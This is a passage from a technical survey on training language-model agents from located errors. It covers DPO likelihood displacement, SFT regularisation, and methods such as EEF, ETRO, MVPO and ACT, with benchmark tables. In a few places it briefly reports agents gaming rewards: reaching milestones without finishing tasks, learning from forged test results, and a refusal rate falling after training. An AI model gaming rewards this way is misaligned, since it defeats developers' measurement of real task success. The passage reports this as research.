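In the first case, the chosen action becomes 2.7 times as likely and the rejected one 7.4 times less likely, as intended. In the second, the rejected action becomes about 400 times less likely, but the chosen one also becomes 7.4 times less likely. The second case has the lower loss, even though training made the good action less likely. The lost probability has gone to actions outside the pair, and the loss does not measure whether those are any good.

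Even the first case is less successful than its loss suggests, because the rejected action is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one, down from 55 times at the start. Training software usually reports "accuracy", the share of pairs in which the chosen action's shift is larger. Both cases count as correct.

Both log-probabilities do fall in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training a small model repeatedly on 100 pairs of chat responses. Between the first and the hundredth pass, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −281 and that of the rejected ones from −259 to −335. The gap grew from 12 to 54, so the loss kept improving.

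### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They produced the catastrophic kind with one prompt and two single-token answers. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

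The cause lies in how a language model chooses its next token. It turns the context into a vector and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector, $W_z$. With one prompt and single-token answers, DPO changes the log-probability of any other token at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-} \rangle,$$

plus a term that is the same for every token. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remaining difference may point in a direction that has little to do with the chosen token's meaning, and an unrelated or opposite token can gain the most.

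For longer responses, the vectors that the model computes for the context at each token also matter. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues predict more displacement for pairs with a high value of

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2,$$

which they call the centered hidden embedding similarity. They trained models on subsets of 512 chat pairs with different scores, and the order of the scores matched the order of the displacement exactly. Pairs with low scores even raised the chosen responses' probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, which is a risk for agents that ramble when they are lost.

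A pair of near-identical tool calls closely resembles the single-token experiment. Suppose the chosen action books a flight with the cabin set to "economy" and the rejected one makes the same call with "business". Everything before the cabin value cancels, so the training signal falls mostly on one or two tokens with the same context. Training can lower the probability of both values and raise that of a third, such as "first" or a word that the booking tool doesn't accept. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows mathematically that the chosen response's probability can fall in this way when the two responses are similar.

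This limits the earlier advice to use near misses as rejected actions. A good near miss should do something different from the chosen action, not just differ in a detail of the wording. If the mistake really is a single argument, the pair is still worth having, but the loss needs some protection for the chosen action.

The damage can be large when most pairs are too similar. Razin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs that were least similar, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked. But few agent developers could use a filter this strict, since keeping 15% of CSO's 671 pairs would leave only about 100. Razin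 and colleagues think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction-following. For an agent, much of it may only be a change in how the reasoning is phrased.

### Adding an SFT term

The simplest protection is to add the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term. In the gradient, the chosen action now has a coefficient of $\beta w + \alpha$ and the rejected one still has $-\beta w$. The DPO part fades as training separates the pair, but the SFT part doesn't. With $\alpha = 1$, the total loss is 11.2 in the first numerical case and 14.1 in the second, so the first is now the better one. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.025 would be enough to reverse the order here.

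*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows the effect in a toy problem, where plain DPO drives both probabilities towards zero and adding an SFT term prevents this. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more than the SFT term did.

The best evidence from agents comes from IPR, which adds three losses with equal weight: DPO on whole runs, DPO on step-level pairs with their continuations, and SFT on the expert's runs. Xiong and colleagues removed each loss in turn and measured the average reward, out of 100, in the online shop, household tasks in new rooms, and InterCodeSQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database.

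| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (SFT only) | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| All three losses | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without whole-run DPO | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without step-level DPO | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without SFT | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Without the SFT term, the agent ended up worse than the starting model in two of the three environments, and its database score fell by almost half. Xiong and colleagues expected such a problem because far fewer actions are correct than incorrect in agent tasks. Database queries are an extreme case, because the agent can write any text but only queries with exact syntax run. A small loss of probability on the right query can therefore lower the score substantially.

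Removing the step-level loss lowered performance by 3 to 5 points, and removing the whole-run loss lowered it by 1 to 2. With 134 to 200 test tasks per environment, the drop of 1 to 2 points is within the noise.

ETO also uses DPO on agent runs, yet it improved all its agents without an SFT term. This may be because Song and colleagues trained on their pairs at a learning rate of 0.000001, whereas Xiong and colleagues searched between 0.00001 and 0.00005, 10 to 50 times higher. The SFT term may matter most when the updates are large.

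### β, the learning rate and the number of steps

A larger $\beta$ limits how far training has to move the policy. Reaching a loss of 0.13 requires a gap of 4 between the log-probability shifts of the chosen and rejected actions with $\beta = 0.5$, but a gap of 20 with $\beta = 0.1$. The larger gap leaves much more room for the chosen action's probability to fall. A lower learning rate and fewer steps also limit the movement, but they apply to every pair equally, while a larger $\beta$ reduces the updates most on pairs that training has already separated.

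In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) tried 16 combinations of these settings on a 9-billion-parameter agent doing the customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench. Tang compared successful and failed runs of the same task and paired the two actions at the point where the runs diverged, which gave 161 pairs. Three of the combinations show the pattern. The chosen reward is the chosen action's shift relative to the reference, and the margin is the gap between the chosen and rejected rewards.

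| β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best overall |
| 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Overfitted; banking tasks collapsed |
| 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Lost earlier skills in airline and retail tasks |

The first two differ only by 50 training steps. The margin grew as the agent got worse, and the most damaged agent also had the highest accuracy. Of the three measures, only the sign of the chosen reward separated the good agent from the bad ones.

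DPO raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.338 to 0.355. That gain was on the tasks that had supplied the pairs, and Tang also chose the settings by their scores on those tasks. The warning signs are more useful than the gain, though they come from one model and one benchmark.

The history in each pair should include the full system prompt that the agent will receive after training. An earlier version of Tang's agent was trained on pairs that left out the planning instructions it received in use, and its reward fell from 0.349 to 0.296.

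### Length normalization

Developers who keep whole runs or long continuations in their pairs face a further problem with the formula. DPO's derivation relies on the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ cancelling because both responses share a context. In a run of many steps, each history has its own factor, and two runs that visit different histories don't cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, propose a loss called DMPO to fix this. Instead of keeping the policy close to the reference at each history, they keep the overall distribution of visited situations and actions close. This gives a single factor for all steps. A longer run still contains it more times, so they also divide by a discounted length. In the resulting loss, step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps has the weight

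$$\phi(t, T) = \frac{\gamma^{\,t-1} - \gamma^{\,T}}{1 - \gamma^{\,T}},$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (The formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$, but the derivation requires it.) In a ten-step run with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has a weight of 1, the fifth 0.47 and the last 0.06. However long the run is, the weights add up to less than $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 in this case, so a long failed run can't dominate the loss.

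In one test, DPO's performance fell quickly as the failed runs in its pairs got longer, while DMPO's stayed steady. But DMPO's overall gains were mostly small. With a 7-billion-parameter model and cleaned data, it beat ETO by 3.9 points on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and by less than one point on unfamiliar ones and in the online shop. Cleaning the data had a larger effect, as discarding failed runs full of repeated actions or meaningless words raised DMPO's score on the familiar tasks from 61.9 to 72.4.

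DMPO also gives early steps more weight, wherever the mistake occurred. In the ten-step example, a mistake at step 9 would receive about 3% of the total weight, compared with 10% under plain DPO. A pair of single actions avoids the problem because both actions have the same history, so $Z(h_t)$ cancels exactly.

### Starting too far from the chosen responses

An SFT term and a low learning rate don't always prevent failure. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shortened recorded runs of an agent that answers questions about images with search tools, then used each shortened run as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They made several sets of pairs this way and ran DPO on each, starting from the same model, fine-tuned on the original runs. The loss included an SFT term, $\beta$ was 0.1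 and the learning rate was 0.0000005.

Training diverged on one set of pairs, and the resulting agent overran its context window on all four benchmarks. A language model had shortened the runs in that set by deleting every step it considered redundant, including some whose facts the agent used later. When Chen and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on the shortened runs, training on the same pairs went normally and average accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

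They conclude that the pairs pushed the shared model away from the kind of text it knew. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because training went through this set of 4,446 pairs only about once, whereas it went through the smaller sets three or four times without diverging. If the agent would seldom produce anything like the chosen responses, the remedy is to fine-tune it on them before training on the pairs. This matters most when the chosen actions come from an expert whose style is very different from the agent's.

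### What the rejected half contributes

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) splits the DPO gradient into the part that raises the probability of the chosen response and the part that lowers the probability of the rejected one. For each earlier checkpoint, the paper calculates whether each part was moving the model towards or away from the final model's answers to held-out prompts.

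On prompts like those in training, most of the training effect came from the chosen half. On related but new kinds of prompt, the chosen half at first moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected half moved it away, but later in training these effects reversed. Removing the rejected half early or the chosen half late made the final model worse, so whichever half is moving the model away from its final answers seems to usefully restrain the other.

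Wang and colleagues also tested a schedule that moves gradually from the chosen half alone to the rejected half alone. It beat standard DPO, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing either half at those stages does harm. Ending on the rejected half alone also looks risky for an agent, since nothing then keeps the probability of the chosen actions from falling. All their DPO tests used chat data, so they are a weak reason to change the recipe for agents.

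*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that the chosen response matters more than the rejected one. When the chosen response was always the best available, changing the quality of the rejected one had no consistent effect. If this holds for agents, a developer with limited resources should use most of them to verify the chosen actions, though the rejected ones still need some checking.

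### Repeated rounds

When developers repeat the whole cycle with the newly trained agent, performance usually rises for a few rounds and then falls. Xiong and colleagues report the following rewards for IPR.

| Round | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| 2 | 63.7 | 58.2 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 74.7 |
| 4 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 71.4 |

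IPR's headline scores are the highest in each column and come from different rounds. They appear to have been chosen by performance on the test tasks, which makes them slightly too high.

Li and colleagues compared three methods over several rounds on the 39 easiest GAIA questions, where their starting agent scored 46.2%. ETO improved at first but fell below that level by round 3. IPR reached 56.4% in rounds 2 and 3, and CSO reached 61.5% in both rounds. Li and colleagues attribute ETO's decline to its penalty on every action in a failed run, which gradually makes the agent unlearn correct behaviour. This explanation is consistent with the gradient, and ETO's decline is the clearest result here. CSO beat IPR by only two questions, and holding steady for one extra round doesn't show that CSO avoids the later decline seen in IPR.

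Xiong and colleagues blame overfitting to a limited set of training tasks. Each round of IPR or ETO reuses the same tasks and expert runs, so the agent repeatedly trains on the same chosen text. As the agent improves, it also solves the tasks with clear, correctable errors, so a growing share of the remaining failures probably comes from faulty tests, impossible tasks and noisy labels. Both problems get worse with more passes over the old tasks, so it helps to add new ones.

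Pairs collected from an older version of the agent can also do damage. If the agent made a certain mistake 60% of the time when the developer collected the pairs and makes it 2% of the time now, training against that mistake can hardly improve the agent, but it can still lower the probability of good actions. The evidence for the chosen action also becomes less reliable, because the old agent finished the rollouts that verified it. Collecting fresh failures every round, as ETO, IPR and CSO do, avoids most of these problems. A developer who wants to reuse old pairs can sample a few actions from the current agent at each history and drop the pairs whose mistake no longer appears.

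Resetting the reference model each round can hide gradual damage. Li and colleagues use the previous round's agent as the new reference, so the measured change in log-probability restarts from zero. If the log-probability of good actions falls by 2 in each of three rounds, each round's log shows a fall of 2, although the total fall is 6. Comparing the current agent with the original SFT model on a fixed set of good actions shows the total.

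### What to watch during training

The first number to plot is the log-probability of the chosen actions relative to the reference model, measured on held-out pairs. A steady fall is a reason to stop training or strengthen the SFT term, even if the loss and accuracy are improving. It helps to plot the reasoning and the command separately, because a drop in the reasoning's log-probability may only mean that the agent now phrases the same thoughts differently, while a drop in the command's means that it is less likely to take the right action.

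To see where the lost probability went, the developer can sample several actions from the current agent given the history from each held-out pair, and count how many match the chosen action, the rejected action or neither. This doesn't require running the environment. If the share matching neither is growing, the developer can read a few dozen of those actions to see whether they are good alternatives or nonsense.

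Format errors need a separate count because a rising average reward can hide them. In Tang's airline tasks, DPO raised the average reward from 0.667 to 0.713, but the share of runs with missing arguments in a tool call rose from 2% to 6%. These are only a few runs, but displacement between similar calls would cause this kind of damage.

Training can make runs much shorter or much longer. In the study of shortened runs, DPO from the shared model roughly halved the number of messages per question for every set of pairs that trained successfully. Average accuracy changed little, but on a multimodal search benchmark it fell by 4 to 11 points for all five sets, probably because the agents had learned to stop searching too soon. If runs suddenly get longer or hit the step limit more often, the agent may be repeating steps without making progress.

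Finally, the developer should rerun tasks that the agent could solve before training. In Tang's retail tasks, DPO raised the average reward on 28 tasks and lowered it on 18, for a modest net gain. Some of those changes were luck, since an agent that solves a task 80% of the time can fail it on a given attempt without having got worse. Running each task several times before and after training separates real losses from chance. Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps or so, as Chen and colleagues did, lets the developer go back to the last one before the losses began.

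## Other ways to train on a located error

A developer who knows which step of a run mattered can use that knowledge without building a preference pair. Ordinary fine-tuning can train on the useful parts of a run, or on a run with the correction written into it. Unlike DPO, it doesn't push any action's probability down. Reinforcement learning can give each step its own credit. The choice between these methods and preference pairs depends largely on what the developer has available. Some methods need an expert or an environment that can restart from the middle of a run, and others need labels on single steps or enough compute to keep sampling new runs.

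### Training only on critical steps

Masking removes harmful steps from the SFT loss. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) went further and kept only the few steps they considered critical. They gave GPT-4o an expert's run and asked it to summarise the plan, then select at most 30% of the steps. A step qualified if the expert used it to make a plan, notice key information, take a pivotal action or correct an earlier mistake.

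An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on ten environments averaged 65.9 on their test tasks, compared with 60.5 when it trained on every step. In four environments left out of training, it averaged 38.4, compared with 36.2. Some of the test sets are small. Scores on the movie-database tasks move in steps of five points, so the 15-point gain there probably comes from three more tasks solved.

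The choice of steps matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the 30% of steps that the untrained model found least predictable, the averages fell to 53.2 and 22.1, the second of which is below the untrained model's 27.2. They argue that a step can be hard to predict because of the expert's habits, even if the decision is easy, so the model learned to copy the expert's manner.

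ATLAS suits a developer who has expert runs but can't run the environment. It takes one model call per run and no new sampling. But the data contain none of the agent's own runs, so the agent learns nothing about mistakes it makes but the expert doesn't.

### Salvaging the opening of an expert's failed run

Exploring Expert Failures (EEF), from Lan and colleagues, uses restarts to find the useful parts of an expert's runs, including failed runs. For a 20-step run, the agent tries once to finish the task from each of the situations after steps 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. If the agent always fails from the beginning but succeeds after step 3, the expert's first three actions apparently supplied something the agent lacked. EEF joins those actions to the agent's successful ending and fine-tunes the agent on the result. If several restarts succeed, EEF uses the one with the fewest expert actions, so the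 agent has less unfamiliar behavior to learn.

EEF also looks for recoveries. If the agent succeeds when started after the expert's step 3, fails after step 6 and succeeds again after step 9, the expert probably made a mistake in steps 4 to 6 and repaired it in steps 7 to 9. EEF then trains the agent on the actions from step 7 onwards and masks the first six. In the wall-lamp run described earlier, for example, the agent could solve the task from the start but didn't go back when placed on the page of the wrong lamp.

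With an 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the expert, EEF succeeded on 58.4% of WebShop tasks. RFT, also with six attempts per task in each round, reached 53.6%. On ScienceWorld, EEF reached 68.5% and RFT 62.5%. ETO scored 42.0% on WebShop, below the 46.4% from fine-tuning on the expert's successes alone.

Adding runs by GPT-3.5 raised EEF's WebShop result to 62.0%, although GPT-3.5 solved only 23.2% of the tasks. This version used 11 attempts per task, so part of the gain may come from extra sampling. In a smaller test with equal numbers of attempts, however, restarting from GPT-3.5's runs worked better than restarting from GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues had found that imitating a weak model's failures does harm, but EEF keeps a weak expert's actions only when they lead to a success.

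With only one restart per point, the agent will sometimes succeed or fail by luck. This does less harm in EEF than in preference pairs, where it can mark a sound action as rejected. A lucky success still gives EEF a complete run that solved the task, so at worst the agent learns to imitate some expert actions needlessly. EEF is a good choice when the environment restarts easily and the agent lacks a skill that the expert shows even in its failures. It does not directly discourage an action that the agent takes too often.

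### Writing the correction into the run

Another family of methods teaches the agent to recover by training it on runs in which an agent makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it.

In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the agent produce this material itself. As the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes it, a tree search first collects good and bad runs. The agent then reads each bad run, labels its actions as good, bad or uncertain, and identifies the first wrong one. Each training example combines the bad run up to that step, a short reflection on what went wrong, and the ending of a good run. Fine-tuning on these examples improves the agent, which can then repeat the process.

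The join between the two runs can cause problems. If the mistaken action changed the environment, the good ending may no longer follow from it. The agent would also seldom write such an abrupt change of course unprompted. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), which uses similar constructed runs in reinforcement learning, deals with the second problem by giving less weight to tokens that are out of character for the model. Each token $y_t$ gets the score

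$$s_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + H_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how undecided it is at that point. A token with a probability of 1% scores about −4.5 if the model was nearly certain of a different token ($H_t = 0.1$). It scores zero if the model was choosing among 100 equally likely ones. Only the first is out of character.

STeP avoids the mismatch with the environment by correcting the agent while the task is still running. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on half of their expert runs. The agent then attempted the tasks from the other half while a 110-billion-parameter model checked every step. In one shopping task, the agent had to buy a beige bath brush but selected green. The larger model wrote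 a first-person reflection that green didn't match the request and the corrected action, clicking on beige. The agent then went on to buy the right brush.

Chen and colleagues kept only successful runs that contained a correction, which left 708. They retrained the original Llama 2 model on these runs plus the first half of the expert data, with the mistaken steps masked. Its average reward was 0.672, compared with 0.624 when trained on half the expert runs alone and 0.636 when trained on all of them. Adding the 708 corrected runs therefore raised the reward more than adding the roughly 2,800 expert runs they replaced. The gain over training on all the expert runs was smaller with newer models, at 1.3 points for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Mistral.

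Masking the mistaken steps made little difference to the average reward, which was 0.665 without masking. The effect varied widely between environments, from a gain of 8 points on unfamiliar science tasks to a loss of 10 on familiar household tasks. With 134 to 211 tasks in each test set, some of that variation is probably noise.

Agent-R also had mixed results when another team tested it. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success on familiar household tasks from 85.7% to 87.9%, but lowered success on shopping tasks from 28.0% to 24.1% and the average science score from 21.9 to 17.0. A weaker 7-billion-parameter model improved on all the test sets. The comparison changed the original method slightly by counting the agent's first departure from an expert's run as the error, though such a departure may be harmless.

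Spliced corrections are most useful where mistakes are common, visible and reversible. They teach the agent what to do after it has chosen the green brush, whereas a preference pair would make it less likely to choose green. The two could complement each other, but a correction comes too late for mistakes that often can't be undone, such as a payment or a deletion.

### ETRO: different credit before, at and after the error

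Most current reinforcement learning for agents builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the results. With $R_i$ as the reward of run $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma_R$ as the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, every action in the run gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}.$$

If two of eight runs succeed, each action in a successful run gets +1.73 and each action in a failed run gets −0.58. The credit assignment problem arises again here because every action in a run gets the same score, whether or not it contributed to the outcome.

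ETRO, the method from Huang and Zhu that stops extra guidance at the error, adds a second signal that depends on the step. After each run, a separate 27-billion-parameter model, the writer, reads the whole record and produces up to three things:

1. A general guide to doing the task well, for successful and failed runs alike.
2. For a failed run, the number of the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired.
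3. For the same run, a correction that describes this error, its consequence and a better action.

The agent never sees these texts while it works. ETRO uses them afterwards to rescore what the agent wrote. For each token $y$ with context $c$, it compares the token's probability with and without the text $g$ in the prompt:

$$\Delta = \log \pi(y \mid c, g) - \log \pi(y \mid c).$$

If the text makes the token more likely, $\Delta$ is positive and training reinforces the token. If the correction is to check the price first, the tokens that opened an expensive product become less likely, so $\Delta$ is negative and training discourages them. The total advantage is $A_i + \lambda\Delta$. The text $g$ is the general guide before the error and the correction at the error. After the error, ETRO sets $\Delta$ to zero, so those steps get only the outcome signal. Successful runs, and failed runs in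 which the writer finds no clear error, get the general guide throughout.

The method stops at the error because advice written for the original situation may not fit the new one. Huang and Zhu checked this on failed WebShop runs by comparing $\Delta$ with an estimate of how good each action was. For the general guide, the correlation was 0.59 before the error and 0.01 after it.

At the error step, ETRO trains mainly on the action the agent took, which plays much the same role as the rejected action in a preference pair. But ETRO is not preference learning, because the better action is only described, never taken, and no loss compares it with the original.

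### What ETRO's controls show about location

Huang and Zhu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several versions of the method, changing only where they applied each signal. This is the most direct available test of whether finding the right step matters. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Signal added to the outcome | WebShop | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 62.0 | 65.7 |
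| General guide on every step | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| General guide up to the error, no correction | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ETRO, with a random step treated as the error | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| ETRO, with the correction moved to a random earlier step | 75.4 | not reported |
| ETRO, with the correction moved to a random later step | 71.8 | not reported |
| ETRO, with the general guide resuming after the error | 77.6 | 77.6 |
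| ETRO | 80.8 | 79.1 |

Most of the improvement over GRPO comes from the general guide, which needs no located error. Locating the error and treating it separately adds 3.6 points on WebShop. But a poor locator can be worse than none. Choosing the location at random scores 4.4 points lower than using the general guide on every step, and a correction at the wrong step is also worse than no correction, even though its text is the same.

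The 8-point gap between the diagnosed step and a random one is about three standard errors for a test of 500 tasks. The smaller gaps are less certain, especially on ALFWorld, where a six-point gap is a difference of eight tasks. Huang and Zhu report one score for each version, so it isn't clear how much another training run would change their ranking.

The large effects of the extra signal are also odd, because $\lambda$ is only 0.001. If the correction lowers a token's log-probability by 2, the advantage changes by 0.002, compared with an outcome signal of 0.58 in the example above. The effects may be large partly because the outcome signal is zero whenever all the runs in a group end the same way, which leaves the writer's texts as the only signal for those tasks.

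A separate test supports leaving the later steps alone. The researchers planted a plausible but recoverable wrong action in WebShop runs and let the trained agents continue. The ETRO agent recovered in 63.8% of attempts, compared with 54.6% for the agent also trained with the general guide after the error.

On 100 failed WebShop runs, the writer picked the same error step as a human annotator 84% of the time. These runs have at most 15 steps, and the writer is given the outcome. Judges did far worse at locating errors in long coding runs, so ETRO's gain from locating errors may not carry over to those runs.

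With a 7-billion-parameter model, ETRO solved 85.8% of WebShop tasks and 97.0% of ALFWorld tasks, the highest scores in the paper's comparison. Huang and Zhu took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, which may have used different training and test settings, so the controls are better evidence than this comparison.

### When every run in a group fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a task if every attempt fails, because every reward equals the mean. GiGPO, a later method, compares what happened after different runs reached the same state, but it has the same problem if every continuation fails. In *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, Zhou and Li (2026) found that early in WebShop training, over 90% of steps got no credit under GRPO and about 65% got none under GiGPO.

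Their method, milestone viability potential policy optimization (MVPO), rewards progress within the failed runs. In one household task, the agent has to cool a mug and put it on the countertop. One failed run picks up the mug and approaches the fridge, while the others pick up the wrong object or wander about. MVPO groups states that show similar progress and gives each group $c$ a potential $\Phi(c)$. The potential is higher if the agent has reached milestones such as holding the right object, or if other runs succeeded after passing through similar states. It is lower if the agent is going in circles. The credit for a step that leads from group $c$ to group $c'$ is

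$$A = \gamma\,\Phi(c') - \Phi(c),$$

with $\gamma$ as a discount factor. MVPO uses this credit only at states that several runs reached and that all led to the same result. It weakens the credit as the agent's success rate rises.

Zhou and Li report success rates of 91.1% on ALFWorld and 70.3% on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three training seeds, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. The gains over GiGPO shrank to 1.1 and 2.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, presumably because a stronger agent produces fewer groups in which every run fails.

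MVPO needs to fade the progress credit. When Zhou and Li kept it at full strength, WebShop success fell to 60.4%, below GiGPO's, although the average partial score stayed about the same. The agent may have learned to reach milestones instead of finishing the task. MVPO also needs a developer to define the milestones for each environment, which is easy for a task like fetching a mug but hard for open-ended research.

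*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the average result of all the runs that passed through a state as that state's potential, instead of relying on milestones. An action in a failed run gets credit if it leads to a state from which other runs succeeded. If every run in the group fails and the environment gives no partial rewards, all the potentials are zero and no action gets credit.

Re-running from the middle of an attempt fails on the same tasks, so MVPO is one of the few ways to learn from them without an expert. It can distinguish a good opening from a useless one, but it doesn't find a decisive error.

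### Learning to choose between two actions

Liu and colleagues' agentic critical training (ACT) uses pairs of actions without a preference loss. At each step of an expert's successful run, they sample one action from the untrained model and discard it if it matches the expert's. They then show the model both actions in random order and ask it to reason about which is better. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for picking the expert's action, regardless of its reasoning.

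An 8-billion-parameter model picked the expert's action in 45% of held-out pairs from household tasks before training and 86.5% after. The model then goes through ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's runs and, optionally, reinforcement learning in the environment. In use, it acts without comparing candidate actions.

Liu and colleagues also ran DPO on the same pairs, followed by the same later stages, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. The household and shopping columns give success rates, and the science column gives an average score.

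| First stage | Household, known rooms | Household, new rooms | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| SFT on the better action | 94.8 | 92.8 | 37.7 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| ACT | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

ACT beat DPO by one to three points in every column. DPO produced more than half of ACT's gain on shopping tasks and about three quarters on science tasks, but it didn't help on household tasks. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

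Like Agentic-DPO, ACT assumes that the expert's action is better whenever it differs from the agent's. It also trains on every step of the expert's runs, decisive or not. A natural next experiment would be to use ACT on verified pairs from the agent's own failures, where an outcome determines which action is labeled better.

### Requirements compared with preference pairs

The table sets these methods beside critical step optimization (CSO), the procedure for building verified pairs described earlier.

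| Method | Expert model | Restarts from the middle | New runs by the agent | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | Proposes better actions | Yes | Failed runs, then one rollout per promising alternative | A judge scores each step |
| ATLAS | Supplies successful runs | No | None | A model selects up to 30% of steps |
| EEF | Supplies all its runs, failures included | Yes | Six per task in each round | Come from the restarts |
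| Agent-R | Not needed | Yes, for the tree search | A tree search in each round | The agent labels its own steps |
| STeP | Checks every step live | No | One assisted run per task | Come from the expert |
| ETRO | Only the writer | No | Eight per task, throughout training | The writer names one step per failed run |
| MVPO | Not needed | No | Eight per task, throughout training | None, but needs milestones |
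| ACT | Supplies successful runs | No | None in the first stage | None |

ETRO and MVPO don't need to restore intermediate states, but they need far more runs. Huang and Zhu's WebShop training took 160 steps with 128 runs each, or about 20,000 runs, and the writer had to read every one. This is practical for a simulated shop with at most 15 steps per run. For coding tasks that take dozens of steps in a live software environment, building a few hundred verified pairs is likely to take much less compute.

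Preference pairs are also a fixed dataset before training starts, so the developer can search them for harmful shortcuts and false labels, delete the bad pairs, and train again with different settings. The supervised methods share this advantage. In online reinforcement learning, the agent may already have learned from a forged test result by the time anyone notices it.

If the environment can't restart from the middle of a run, the choice of method depends mostly on what kind of expert is available. If there are only stored expert runs, both ATLAS and ACT are possible, but ACT takes more compute. If an expert can watch the agent work, STeP adds practice in recovering from the agent's own mistakes. If there is no expert, reinforcement learning is the main option, and ETRO's extra signal is worth adding if the writer can reliably find errors in a sample of the agent's failures.

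Verified pairs work better when the agent often takes a particular wrong action, is capable of a better one, and acts in an environment that is easy to restart. None of the supervised methods above directly lowers the probability of the wrong action. An agent that lacks a skill altogether first needs examples of it, which EEF can find even in runs where the expert failed.

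## When step-level pairs beat rejection sampling

RFT is simpler to run than any method that locates errors, so step-level pairs are worth building only if they produce a better agent. In the few studies that compare the two directly, step-level pairs usually did better, by anywhere from almost nothing to 15 percentage points. The largest margin comes from a study in which the step-level method used an expert model and RFT did not.

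### The direct comparisons

Li and colleagues ran the widest comparison. They trained separate copies of one 8-billion-parameter agent with RFT, ETO, IPR, CSO and a method they call Step-DPO, which builds pairs at every step from a judge's scores without checking whether the preferred action leads to success. They tested the agents on GAIA's 103 text questions and on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 questions that require long web searches.

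In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025), Gao, Sun and colleagues reran SFT, RFT, ETO and IPR on two newer models, with three random seeds for each version. The table compares both studies with the original 2024 results for ETO (Song and colleagues) and IPR (Xiong and colleagues). Rows marked "reward" give the average reward out of 100, and the others give the percentage of tasks solved.

| Study and model | Runs used for SFT | Test (number of tasks) | SFT | RFT | Whole-run pairs (ETO) | Step-level pairs |
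|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 8B | 47,000 | GAIA text (103) | 35.9 | 34.9 | 38.9 | Step-DPO 38.9, IPR 44.6, CSO 49.5 |
| Same | Same | XBench (100) | 23.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | Step-DPO 25.0, IPR 24.0, CSO 29.0 |
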